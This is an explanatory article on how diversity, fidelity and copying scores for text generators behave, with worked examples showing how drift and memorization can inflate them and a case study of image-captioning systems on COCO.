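# Diversity, fidelity and copying in the evaluation of open-ended text generators

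## What diversity, fidelity and copying scores measure

An open-ended text generator is a program that writes text for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as captioning a photograph, writing a story from a one-line premise, or replying in a conversation. Most are now language models, which learn to predict what comes next in a passage from a large body of text called the training data. Because there is no single correct answer to compare the output with, researchers judge it on several properties. Diversity is how much the texts differ from one another. Fidelity is how well an output answers its prompt, the instruction or opening text that the user supplies. When there is no prompt, fidelity is how closely the outputs resemble a reference text, usually written by people. Researchers also check whether the program has copied passages from its training data, because a copied sentence is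 little evidence of what the program can write on its own.

Most scores for diversity, fidelity and copying are simple fractions, but a single flaw can change several of them at once, and sometimes it improves them.

Take the prompt "Write one sentence about a dog at the beach", and suppose that the training data held only two sentences, "the dog ran along the beach" and "a child played in the sand". (A real model needs billions of words; two sentences keep the arithmetic short.) The generator returns three outputs:

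- faithful: "the dog dug in the sand"
- copied: "the dog ran along the beach"
- off-topic: "interest rates rose again in march"

A person notices at once that the off-topic sentence ignores the prompt, but detecting the copied sentence requires a search through the training data. A program that only counts words would rate the off-topic sentence highest for variety, because it shares just one word, "in", with the other two. The off-topic sentence is an example of drift, which is an output's departure from what its prompt asked for.

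### How a language model varies its output

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Two runs on the same prompt therefore tend to diverge within a few words. In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so every run on the same prompt gives the same text.

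Temperature reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If the model computes the number $u_i$ for token $i$, then at temperature $t$ the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

Suppose the candidates after "the dog" are "ran", "dug" and "rose", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the generator nearly always writes "ran" or "dug". At temperature 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so "rose" appears about one time in five.

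Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities, so with k = 2 "rose" disappears and the other two tokens get 0.67 and 0.33. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that no single k suits every position in a text. A small k makes the text bland when hundreds of words would fit, and a large k lets in unsuitable words when only one or two would fit.

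An experimenter can raise almost any diversity score by changing a sampling setting, such as temperature, without training the model further. The extra variety comes from less probable tokens, which include both surprising good choices and plain mistakes.

### The basic scores

The crudest measures treat each output as a block:

$$\text{unique share} = \frac{\text{different outputs}}{\text{outputs generated}} \qquad \text{seen-in-training share} = \frac{\text{outputs found word for word in the training data}}{\text{outputs generated}}$$

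For the three sentences above, these shares are 3/3 and 1/3. Small changes in wording can change both sharply. If the generator had written "the dog ran along a beach", the seen-in-training share would have dropped to zero, even though that sentence is hardly original.

The type/token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The faithful and copied sentences each score 5/6, because "the" occurs twice, and the off-topic one scores 6/6. Joined together, the three sentences score 13/18, or 0.72. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) warn in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that the ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer. This makes texts of unequal length hard to compare.

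Distinct-n extends the idea to n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total } n\text{-grams}}$$

The three sentences contain fifteen word pairs, and only "the dog" occurs twice, so distinct-2 is 14/15, or 0.93. Distinct-1 is the type/token ratio. Denominators differ between papers, so readers should check them before comparing scores. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* and divided both by the number of words, which would turn 14/15 into 14/18. More recent papers such as *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) and *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) divide the number of distinct n-grams by the total number of n-grams. Distinct-n also has the type/token ratio's problem with length. Liu, Sabour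 and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, found that it penalizes longer texts and proposed a correction.

n-gram novelty is the fraction of an output's n-grams that do not occur in the training data. It catches the partial copying that a word-for-word match misses. In the faithful sentence one word of six is new ("dug"), two pairs of five, three triples of four, and all three runs of four words. The fraction climbs with n because any run that contains a new run is itself new, and for that reason Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, plot it as a curve over many values of n. On word pairs the copied sentence has a novelty of 0, the faithful one 0.4 and the off-topic one 1.

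Novelty and diversity are easy to confuse because both measure difference, novelty from the training data and diversity among a model's outputs. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) illustrate the distinction with two extreme cases in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* A model that copies a thousand different training sentences is diverse but not novel, while one that repeats a single new sentence a thousand times is novel but not diverse.

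BLEU measures n-gram overlap between an output and one or more reference texts. It was designed for machine translation, where the references are human translations.

$$\text{BLEU} = b \cdot (p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference, with repeats counted only as often as they occur in a reference, and $b$ is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. N is usually 4, but this example uses N = 2 to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose the reference is "the dog swam in the sea", a person's answer to the same prompt. Four of the faithful sentence's six words and two of its five word pairs match the reference, so its BLEU is $\sqrt{4/6 \times 2/5}$, or 0.52. The copied sentence gets 0.32 and the off-topic one 0. The order is sensible, but the copied sentence answers the prompt as well as the faithful one does, and it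 scores lower because its wording happens to be less similar to one person's sentence.

When a task doesn't supply a reference for each prompt, researchers sometimes use an entire corpus as the reference. The score then rewards copying. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that a generator that only repeats one sentence from the corpus gets 100%. A grammatical sentence scores lower if it contains n-grams that aren't in the corpus.

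Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned BLEU into a diversity score by letting the outputs serve as one another's references. For a set $S$ of outputs,

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s,\; S \setminus \{s\})$$

A lower Self-BLEU means the outputs are more varied. The score was designed to detect mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing the same text or a small set of near-copies. In the example, the faithful sentence scores 0.37 against the other two, the copied one 0.32 and the off-topic one 0. These average to a Self-BLEU of 0.23. The score depends on the number of outputs, since each additional one is another chance for a match. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to score random subsets of equal size from each collection.

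### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a given text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the four words of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely words at every step. Researchers normally compute perplexity on held-out text, which is human writing excluded from the training data. A low value shows that the model has learned the language well, but it doesn't show what text sampled from the model looks like.

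Generative perplexity is the perplexity that a separate, fixed language model assigns to the generator's own outputs. McCoy and colleagues use it as a rough proxy for quality, but acknowledge that repetitive text can also have low perplexity.

### Three kinds of variety

"Diversity" covers at least three things. The first is variety within one output, which is low when a text repeats itself. The second is variety among a generator's answers to the same prompt. The third is variety across different prompts, which is low when the generator falls back on a stock reply.

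A set of replies can have low diversity even when each reply scores high on its own. Li and colleagues trained a conversation model on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles and listed its most probable replies. The top reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know" each time. Each reply has a perfect type/token ratio of 3/3 because its three words are all different, but the ratio for the three replies pooled is 3/9.

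| Score | What it compares | Variety it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Type/token ratio of one output | Words inside that output | Within one output |
| Type/token ratio or distinct-n of pooled outputs | All words or n-grams in the pool | Within outputs and between them, mixed together |
| Unique share | Whole outputs | Among outputs to one prompt, or across prompts, depending on the pool |
| Self-BLEU | Each output with the others | Among outputs to one prompt, or across prompts, depending on the pool |
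| Seen-in-training share, n-gram novelty | Outputs with the training data | None |
| BLEU against human references | Each output with human text | None |
| Perplexity, generative perplexity | A text with a model's predictions | None |

The formula for distinct-n is the same whether the pool holds a hundred answers to one prompt or one answer to each of a hundred prompts, but the results mean different things. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares a range of diversity scores on news summaries, takes one output per input and joins them all into a single string. A high score there partly reflects the articles themselves, since they mention different names and places.

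Self-BLEU barely detects repetition within an output. Two outputs that read "no no no no" and "ha ha ha ha" share no words, so their Self-BLEU is 0, the best possible score, even though their pooled distinct-1 is only 2/8. Researchers who care about such loops measure them separately. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) lists one such score, seq-rep-n, which is one minus the distinct-n of a single text.

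### The prompt is missing from the formulas

The diversity formulas do not include the prompt. If the prompt changed from "a dog at the beach" to "the central bank's latest decision", the three sentences would keep the same unique share, type/token ratio, distinct-n and Self-BLEU, even though the faithful sentence would become off-topic and the off-topic one faithful. The two copying scores would also stay the same, because they use only the sentences and the training data.

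Nonsense therefore scores very well on diversity and novelty. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) observe in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* that a model that generates random words gets a perfect Self-BLEU. *Diversifying Task-oriented Dialogue Response Generation with Prototype Guided Paraphrasing* (2020) points out that a system could maximize diversity as measured by distinct-n by giving every word the same probability, but its replies would be useless. Random text is also highly novel, so McCoy and colleagues treat high novelty as a good sign only when quality is also high.

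Real generators get partway there. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to generate 5,000 passages at each of many sampling settings, and compared them with human web text. The perplexities below are based on GPT-2's own probabilities, so they measure how unlikely the generated text is under the model that produced it.

| Setting | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
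| Greedy decoding | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.39 | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.35 | 10.25 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.32 | 13.82 |
| Pure sampling (temperature 1, no cut-off) | 0.28 | 22.73 |
| Human text | 0.31 | 12.38 |

Pure sampling scores best on Self-BLEU alone, ahead even of human text. But when the model had to continue a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, pure sampling produced a confused passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros" and their lunch. Holtzman and colleagues describe such text as incoherent and almost unrelated to its context. Some rise in perplexity is unavoidable as the cut-off loosens, and *Mirostat* (2020) derives how it grows with k. Holtzman and colleagues advise aiming for the perplexity of human text rather than an extreme value. That seems right for Self-BLEU as well, since pure sampling's 0.28 is further from the human score than 0.32 is,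 and it errs towards too much diversity.

The unique share is an even weaker measure, because it can rank the worst text highest. In *Autoregressive Text Generation Beyond Feedback Loops*, Schmidt, Mandt and Hofmann (2019) had several systems each generate 100,000 short sentences without prompts. One system chose each word without directly taking neighboring words into account. All of its sentences were different, giving a unique share of 100%, but their perplexity under a simple word-pair model was 158.5. A version that did link neighboring words had a unique share of 98% and a perplexity of 40.1, while held-out human sentences had 99% and 26.7.

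In conversation, too, the most varied system may not be the closest to human replies. Among the systems that Li and colleagues compared on Twitter exchanges, the one with the highest distinct-1 (0.101) had a BLEU of 4.44 out of 100, while the one with the highest BLEU (5.22) had a distinct-1 of 0.051.

### Ways to measure fidelity

To detect drift, an evaluator has to compare the output with the prompt or with a human answer to it. BLEU against a reference compares it with a human answer. The simplest comparison with the prompt is to count how many of the prompt's content words appear in the output. With "dog" and "beach" as the content words, the copied sentence scores 2/2, the faithful one 1/2 and the off-topic one 0/2. Word overlap detects the drift but ranks the copied sentence above the faithful one, because the faithful one uses "sand" instead of "beach".

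Embedding similarity is less strict. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, and similar meanings get similar lists. The evaluator computes one embedding for the prompt and one for the output and measures the angle between them, so "sand" gets some credit for being close in meaning to "beach". These similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* applied BERTScore, an embedding-based measure, to pairs of texts drawn from different news stories. The averages for human writing and six language models ranged only from 0.67 to 0.70, so they barely distinguish one source from another.

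Prompt ranking measures how often a language model assigns a text a higher probability after its true prompt than after any of several decoys.

Human ratings remain the standard for checking all other measures. Celikyilmaz and colleagues distinguish several questions that raters answer. Adequacy, a term from translation, is how much of the source's meaning survives in the output. Coherence is how well a text fits the context it continues. Fluency concerns grammar, spelling and word choice. Raters can judge it without seeing the prompt, so "Interest rates rose again in March" would get full marks for fluency whatever the prompt was. A paper that reports only fluency therefore has not measured fidelity. Agreement between raters also often falls below the acceptable range on the usual agreement scales.

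Ordinary human ratings measure quality but not diversity, the reverse of diversity scores. People judge texts one at a time or in pairs, as Le Bronnec and colleagues note, so a generator that writes the same excellent sentence for everyone can get top marks. Holtzman and colleagues tried to measure both with HUSE, an existing method that trains a classifier to tell human text from machine text based on how typical people find each passage and how probable it is under the model. The score is high when the classifier fails. Pure sampling got 0.67, top-k with k = 640 got 0.94, and top-k with k = 40, whose text is too predictable, got 0.19. Each setting required 20 raters for each of 200 passages, and few projects pay for that many ratings.

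Model judges are a cheaper substitute for human raters. Earlier judges were networks trained to imitate human scores, but many evaluators now give a language model the text and a list of criteria and ask for a grade. The judge needs the prompt as well as the output to grade fidelity, since it can grade little more than fluency from the output alone.

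## How drift and copying change the scores: a worked example

The three generators in this section are invented. Each receives the same 100 prompts and returns one output per prompt.

The retriever finds the training prompt most similar to the new one and returns the text paired with it. The next section describes a real captioning system that behaves much like this. The faithful generator writes its own sentences and usually keeps to the prompt, but it tends to reuse its wording when two prompts are alike. The drifting generator writes fluent sentences that can be about almost any subject, whatever the prompt.

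| Generator | Different outputs | Outputs seen in training | Outputs that answer the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 62 | 100 | 70 |
| Faithful | 75 | 10 | 90 |
| Drifting | 99 | 0 | 25 |

The drifting generator has the highest unique share, at 99% against 75% and 62% for the other two, and the lowest seen-in-training share, at 0% against 10% and 100%. A paper that reported only these two scores would rank it first on both, although three quarters of its outputs miss the prompt. The agreement between the scores doesn't confirm that ranking, because drift improves both for the same reason. A sentence that could be about anything is unlikely to match either another output or a training sentence.

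### Counting outputs that pass every check

A better count includes only outputs that differ from one another, do not occur in the training data and answer their prompts. An evaluator who has the outputs can count these directly. A reader of a published table usually has only a separate total for each of the three properties, but those totals still limit what the combined count can be.

The retriever's joint count is 0, because all its outputs occur in the training data. The drifting generator's is at most 25, because only 25 of its outputs answer their prompts. The faithful generator produces 75 different texts, but 10 of its outputs occur in the training data and 10 don't answer their prompts. Excluding an output removes at most one different text, and none if another copy of that text remains. The faithful generator's joint count is therefore at least 75 − 10 − 10 = 55, more than twice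 the drifting generator's maximum.

In general, if $n$ outputs include $U$ different texts, $S$ outputs seen in training and $F$ outputs that answer the prompt, the joint count $J$ satisfies

$$U - S - (n - F) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(U,\; n - S,\; F)$$

The limits are not always this informative. Totals of 60, 30 and 70 would give a range from 0 to 60, and finding the exact figure would then require checking the outputs themselves. Multiplying the three shares (0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.61 for the faithful generator) gives a single figure but assumes that copying, repetition and drift are unrelated. They may well be related, for instance if a generator copies mostly on prompts that resemble its training data.

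Chemists who generate molecules by computer have a similar problem. *Improving Small Molecule Generation using Mutual Information Machine* (2022) describes a model that returns its input, a novel molecule, half the time and a different novel molecule the other half. Ten samples contain six different molecules, so uniqueness is 60%. Novelty is 100%, because the formula divides by the number of different molecules rather than the number of samples. A chemist who wants ten different novel molecules therefore needs about 20 samples, despite the perfect novelty score. The joint count avoids this problem if it is divided by the total number of outputs.

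*HypoSpace* (2025), a benchmark in which language models propose hypotheses to fit a set of observations, uses a different denominator. It reports the share of proposals that are valid and the share that are not repeats. It also divides the number of valid, non-repeated proposals by the number of valid hypotheses that exist, which measures how much of the answer space the model has covered. Open-ended writing has no complete list of good answers, so its scores have to use the number of outputs as the denominator instead.

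A joint count gives the size of a failure but not its cause. The retriever would also score 0 if it wrote 100 original sentences that all missed their prompts. *Beyond Flat Walks* (2026), which generates graphs, therefore reports a combined score for valid, unique and novel outputs along with its parts, to separate invalid output from repetition and memorization. Le Bronnec and colleagues use news articles to show a related problem with single scores. They compare a reference collection of world news and sport with one that has only world news and another that adds business and science to the original two subjects. MAUVE, a single score for how closely two collections of text match, is almost identical for both comparisons, although the first collection lacks variety and the second includes subjects outside the reference. Le Bronnec and colleagues instead recommend reporting both precision,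 the share of outputs that fall within the range of the reference texts, and recall, the share of reference texts that fall within the range of the outputs.

The joint count also depends on what the evaluator values. Someone who needs usable captions for a photo archive might prefer the retriever's 70 sound answers to the drifting generator's 25, and wouldn't care that the retriever copied them.

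### Splitting variety into two parts

Information theory explains why a diversity score can't separate the faithful generator from the drifting one. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. A choice among 8 equally likely options carries 3 bits, because $2^3 = 8$, and a choice among 64 carries 6. If $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ the output, then

$$H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X)$$

The left-hand side, $H(Y)$, is the pooled variety, measured as an observer's uncertainty about an output before learning which prompt it answers. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the prompt, so it measures variety among answers to the same prompt. The mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, is the difference between the two. It measures how much the prompt reveals about the output, which equals how much the output reveals about the prompt.

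Take 8 equally likely prompts and five simple generators:

| How the generator answers | $H(Y)$ | $I(X;Y)$ | $H(Y \mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed answer for each prompt, all different | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One of 8 answers at random, whatever the prompt | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One of 64 answers at random, whatever the prompt | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| One of 8 answers written for that prompt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| The same answer to every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

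The generators in the top two rows have the same pooled variety, but only the one with fixed answers uses the prompt. Choosing among 64 answers at random doubles the pooled variety without making any output more relevant. A diversity score computed on the pool estimates something like $H(Y)$, so it would prefer the 64 random answers to the 8 fixed ones. (Generative perplexity has an entropy formula of its own, which matters for the diffusion language models discussed later.)

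In *Conditional Vendi Score*, Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024) found the same confusion when they scored pictures of dogs and birds made by the image generator DALL·E 3. One set showed many breeds in response to similar prompts. The other showed the same dog and the same bird in the different settings that the prompts asked for. Two ordinary diversity scores favored the second set, whose variety came from the prompts, while a score based on $H(Y \mid X)$ favored the first.

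Most prompts have many good answers, and $H(Y \mid X)$ includes that legitimate variety, so a high value is not necessarily a sign of drift. The generator with 8 answers written for each prompt has the same $H(Y \mid X)$ as the one that picks among 8 at random. Human text has a great deal of this variety. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, took openings of three to five tokens from the training data of open language models and compared the original continuations with the models' own. They measured conditional entropy from the similarity between texts and expressed it as an effective number of distinguishable continuations. OLMo's training text scored 339, while the model scored 219 with greedy decoding and 297 with pure sampling. The two other model families they tested, Pythia and GPT-Neo, also scored below their training text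 at every setting. The training text scored higher even though the people who wrote it were clearly not drifting. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the exact gaps may not carry over to whole stories.

Mutual information doesn't show whether outputs answer their prompts either. Suppose a generator always answers the dog prompt with one sentence about interest rates and the interest-rate prompt with one sentence about a dog, and makes similar swaps for the other six prompts. $I(X;Y)$ is then 3 bits, the maximum for 8 prompts, even though every answer is wrong. The formula measures only how much outputs depend on prompts, so their correctness has to be judged separately.

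### Two ways to ignore a prompt

The mutual information between prompts and responses can be zero because a generator gives every prompt the same generic answer, or because its responses drift at random. Diversity scores detect the first problem, since 100 copies of "I don't know" have a unique share of 1%. But random drift raises these scores and can push the unique share to 100%.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in the reasoning that language models write while learning multi-step tasks by trial and error. In "low-entropy collapse", a model writes nearly the same text whatever the input. In "template collapse", its text varies across repeated attempts at the same input but has no real connection to that input. Entropy within each input, a common measure of whether training is going well, stays high during template collapse.

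To detect template collapse, they use a form of prompt ranking in which the decoys are the other prompts in the same training batch. The score is the share of reasoning samples that are more probable given their own prompt than given any decoy. If the reasoning ignores the input, the score falls to chance, which is 1.56% for a batch of 64. On the eight prompts above, the generator with fixed answers would score 100% and both random ones 12.5%. Across their training runs, an estimate of mutual information correlated with final task performance at +0.39, while entropy measures correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14. A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, and those tasks had clear criteria for success, which open-ended writing usually lacks.

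Efforts to cure the generic answer can push a generator towards the random one. Li and colleagues, whose conversation model kept replying "I don't know", changed how the system chose a reply. Instead of the reply $T$ that was most probable given the message $S$, it took the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

The second term penalizes replies that are common whatever the message, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ the system in effect ranks replies by the ratio $p(T \mid S)/p(T)$. Here are some invented probabilities:

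| Reply | $p(T \mid S)$ | $p(T)$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| "I'm going home" | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| "home I'm the going" | 0.000002 | 0.00000005 | 40 |

The penalty moves "I'm going home" above "I don't know", as intended, but the garbled reply ranks first because it is so rare overall. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "I'm going home" comes first and the garbled reply drops to last. In theory any $\lambda$ below 1 should prevent the problem, but Li and colleagues still got ungrammatical replies, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words of each reply. On Twitter exchanges this version raised distinct-1 from 0.023 to 0.033 and BLEU from 4.31 to 4.86. The rise in BLEU suggests that the added diversity was not just random drift, which would have raised only distinct-1.

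More recent diversity scores also need protection from noise. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, show a base model (a language model trained only to predict text) several answers to one prompt and measure how much the last answer still surprises it. Repetitive answers soon become predictable. Random tokens never do, so noise would win. To prevent this, they multiply the surprise by a coherence term, the inverse of the perplexity of the individual answers. They tested the product on artificial sets of answers, using two base models:

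| Set of answers | Score with GPT-2 | Score with Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| One kind of answer | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Several kinds, coherent | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Several kinds, scrambled | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The correction works for pure noise. But with Qwen2.5-3B, the stronger of the two models, it fails for the scrambled answers, which score higher than the coherent ones. Khoriaty and colleagues say the coherent answers scored low because there were only three kinds among the ten, and the model had learned to predict them by the end.

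### Changing the subject within one text

Drift also raises the type/token ratio of a single text. These two texts both have 13 words:

- on one subject: "the dog ran to the sea and the dog swam in the sea"
- changing subject: "the dog ran to the sea and interest rates rose again in march"

The text about the dog has 8 different words, a ratio of 0.62. The text that changes subject has 12, a ratio of 0.92. Its distinct-2 is also higher, at 12/12 against 10/12. A text that stays on its subject has to repeat the words for it, and each repetition lowers the score.

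The effect is smaller in longer texts. *The Effects of Lexical Specialization on the Growth Curve of the Vocabulary* (Baayen, 1996) compared the number of different words at successive points in three novels with the number expected if the words came in random order. The novels had fewer than expected, by up to about 5% of the total vocabulary. The shortfall disappeared when Baayen shuffled the order of the sentences but left each sentence intact, so it was caused by words clustering by topic, not by grammar. For example, "Ahab" occurs 510 times in *Moby-Dick* but not at all in 11 of 40 equal slices of the book.

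Youmans (1991), in *A New Tool for Discourse Analysis*, counted the new words in each stretch of 35 words across more than 100 English narratives, essays and transcripts. New topics and episodes tended to begin with a burst of new vocabulary. But the bursts were barely visible on a simple plot of different words against total words, so one change of subject may barely change the ratio of a long text. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) notes that a high ratio can mean that a text covers many topics or that the author expresses one theme in many ways.

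### How copying hides a poor generator

Copying raises the unique share in a different way. Suppose a fourth generator returns 100 outputs, and 60 of them each copy a different training text. It draws the other 40 from four stock sentences of its own, using each at least once. The collection has 60 + 4 = 64 different outputs, so its unique share is 64%, slightly better than the retriever's. Among the 40 outputs that weren't copied, the unique share is only 4 out of 40, or 10%.

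Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, give the general form of this arithmetic. They treat a generator as a mixture,

$$P_{\text{generator}} = A \cdot P_{\text{own}} + (1 - A) \cdot P_{\text{copied}}$$

where $A$, the authenticity, is the fraction of outputs that the generator did not copy. If the copies all differ from one another and from the generator's own sentences, and the own part has a unique share of $u$, the whole collection has a unique share of $(1 - A) + A u$. Here that is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. Even if the own part were a single sentence repeated 40 times, the total could not fall below 60%. Alaa and colleagues point out that a model could get perfect marks for both fidelity and diversity just by resampling its training data, and their experiments include well-known models that scored highly because they had memorized real examples.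 Their definition of a copy allows for small random changes, so it covers near-copies that a word-for-word search would miss.

Now suppose that the developer blocks the copying and the generator fills all 100 places from its four stock sentences. The unique share drops from 64% to 4%, although the generator's own writing has not changed. The unique share of its own outputs drops from 10% to 4% only because the same four sentences are divided by 100 outputs instead of 40. *Crystalite* (2026), which generates crystal structures, warns that evaluators should compare unique shares, and joint scores that include uniqueness, only at equal sample sizes, although they can estimate the share of valid outputs from a random subset.

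If the program added a random word from a vocabulary of 50,000 to the end of each stock sentence, it would have 200,000 possible outputs, and 100 draws would almost certainly all differ. The unique share would return to 100% and the seen-in-training share would stay at 0%, but the outputs would be the same four sentences with a stray word at the end. Schmidt and colleagues saw variety rise as the text got worse in SeqGAN, a real system that learns to write by trying to fool a classifier. Between 20 and 200 rounds of training, its unique share rose from 58% to 80%, while the perplexity of its sentences under a word-pair model worsened from 22.4 to 53.0.

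Adding a quality score does not expose the copying, because fluent copies raise that score too. Suppose raters give the copied texts 9 out of 10 and the clumsy stock sentences 4 out of 10. The average for the mixed collection is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7. If the copies have a perplexity of 10 under a separate language model and the stock sentences 80, and all are equally long, the perplexity of the collection is $10^{0.6} \times 80^{0.4}$, or about 23. Without the copies, the rating is 4 and the perplexity is 80. A fidelity check may not expose the copying either, since the copied texts may suit their prompts.

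*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) evaluates artificial tutoring and emotional-support conversations. Copies of real conversations would score high on fidelity, so the paper adds an authenticity check. It tests whether each artificial conversation is as far from its nearest training conversation as real conversations are from one another. The paper measures distance on features such as message length and how often the tutor gives direct guidance, so the check compares structure more than exact wording.

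Another safeguard is to remove the copies before computing any other score. *Beyond Flat Walks* does this where possible, recomputing its measures on only the valid graphs that are absent from the training set. For the part-copying generator, the same step would leave 40 outputs with a unique share of 10%, an average rating of 4 and a perplexity of 80.

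## Image captions: retrieval compared with generation

Image captioning offered an early comparison of copying with original writing. The prompt is a photograph and the output is a caption, which is faithful if it describes what the photograph shows. Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Language Models for Image Captioning*, compared several captioning systems and reported both the unique share and the seen-in-training share. One system returned captions that people had written for other photographs, much like the invented retriever in the worked example, and on some scores it beat systems that wrote their own.

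### The photographs and the systems

The photographs came from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes. Its makers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of objects drawn from 80 categories, then paid online workers to write five captions per image (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015, *Microsoft COCO Captions*). The workers had to write at least eight words per caption and describe the important parts of the scene, leaving out people's names, unimportant details and anything that might have happened before or after. These rules probably made the captions more alike than free descriptions would have been. The training set has 82,783 images and 413,915 captions, and Devlin and colleagues tested their systems on 20,244 other images.

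All the systems used the same neural network to analyze the image, so they differed only in how they got from the image to a sentence.

The detector system came from Fang, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*. It first predicts which of the 1,000 most common caption words suit the image. A maximum-entropy language model then builds sentences from those words. If $h$ is the sentence so far and $D$ is the set of detected words not yet used, the probability of the next word $w$ is

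$$p(w \mid h, D) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(w, h, D)\right)}{\sum_v \exp\left(\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(v, h, D)\right)}$$

Each $f_k$ is a simple feature, such as whether $w$ is in $D$ or whether $w$ completes a particular n-gram, and $\lambda_k$ is its learned weight. Once the model has written "dog", the system removes the word from $D$, which encourages the model to mention each detected thing once. The system keeps the 500 best sentences and re-ranks them by probability, length and embedding similarity to the image, which a second model measures. The weights for combining these are chosen to maximize BLEU.

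The recurrent network, which has no word list, compresses 4,096 numbers from the image network into a starting memory of 500 numbers. It then generates one word at a time and updates the memory after each word.

The combined system takes the detector system's 500 candidate sentences and adds one more score to the ranking, the probability that the recurrent network gives each sentence.

The retrieval system finds the 90 training images most similar to the new one and pools their 450 captions. It then picks the "consensus" caption, the one that overlaps most with the others. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, write the rule as

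$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C}\; \max_{M \subset C,\; |M| = m}\; \sum_{c' \in M} \text{Sim}(c, c')$$

where $C$ is the pool of captions and Sim is their n-gram overlap. $M$ contains the $m$ captions most similar to $c$ (here 125), so odd captions in the pool do not affect the result.

Here is a small invented pool, with overlap computed on single words as twice the number of shared words divided by the total length of the two captions:

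| Candidate caption | Average overlap with the other three |
|---|---|
| "a dog on the beach" | 0.61 |
| "a dog runs on the beach" | 0.58 |
| "a brown dog on the sand" | 0.52 |
| "a man throws a red frisbee" | 0.17 |

The consensus step selects the least specific caption about the dog. This is often sensible for an image the system has never seen, since the new dog may be neither brown nor running. In their paper on retrieval, Devlin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between risk and reward, in which "a red car" is better than "a car" if the car is red, but much worse if it is blue. The consensus step also accounts for most of the system's success. A random caption from the single most similar image gets a BLEU score of 11.2 out of 100, compared with 26.0 for the consensus caption.

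### How much the systems repeated and copied

| Source of captions | Unique share | Seen-in-training share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.4% | 4.8% |
| Detector system | 47.0% | 30.0% |
| Recurrent network | 33.1% | 60.3% |
| Combined system | 28.5% | 61.3% |
| Retrieval | 36.6% | 100% |

On unique share alone, retrieval ranks second of the four systems, with about 7,400 different captions to the recurrent network's 6,700. This is likely because the training set contains many human wordings for the same kind of scene, and slightly different sets of neighbors lead to different wordings. The recurrent network searches for the most probable sentence, so it tends to repeat the same wording.

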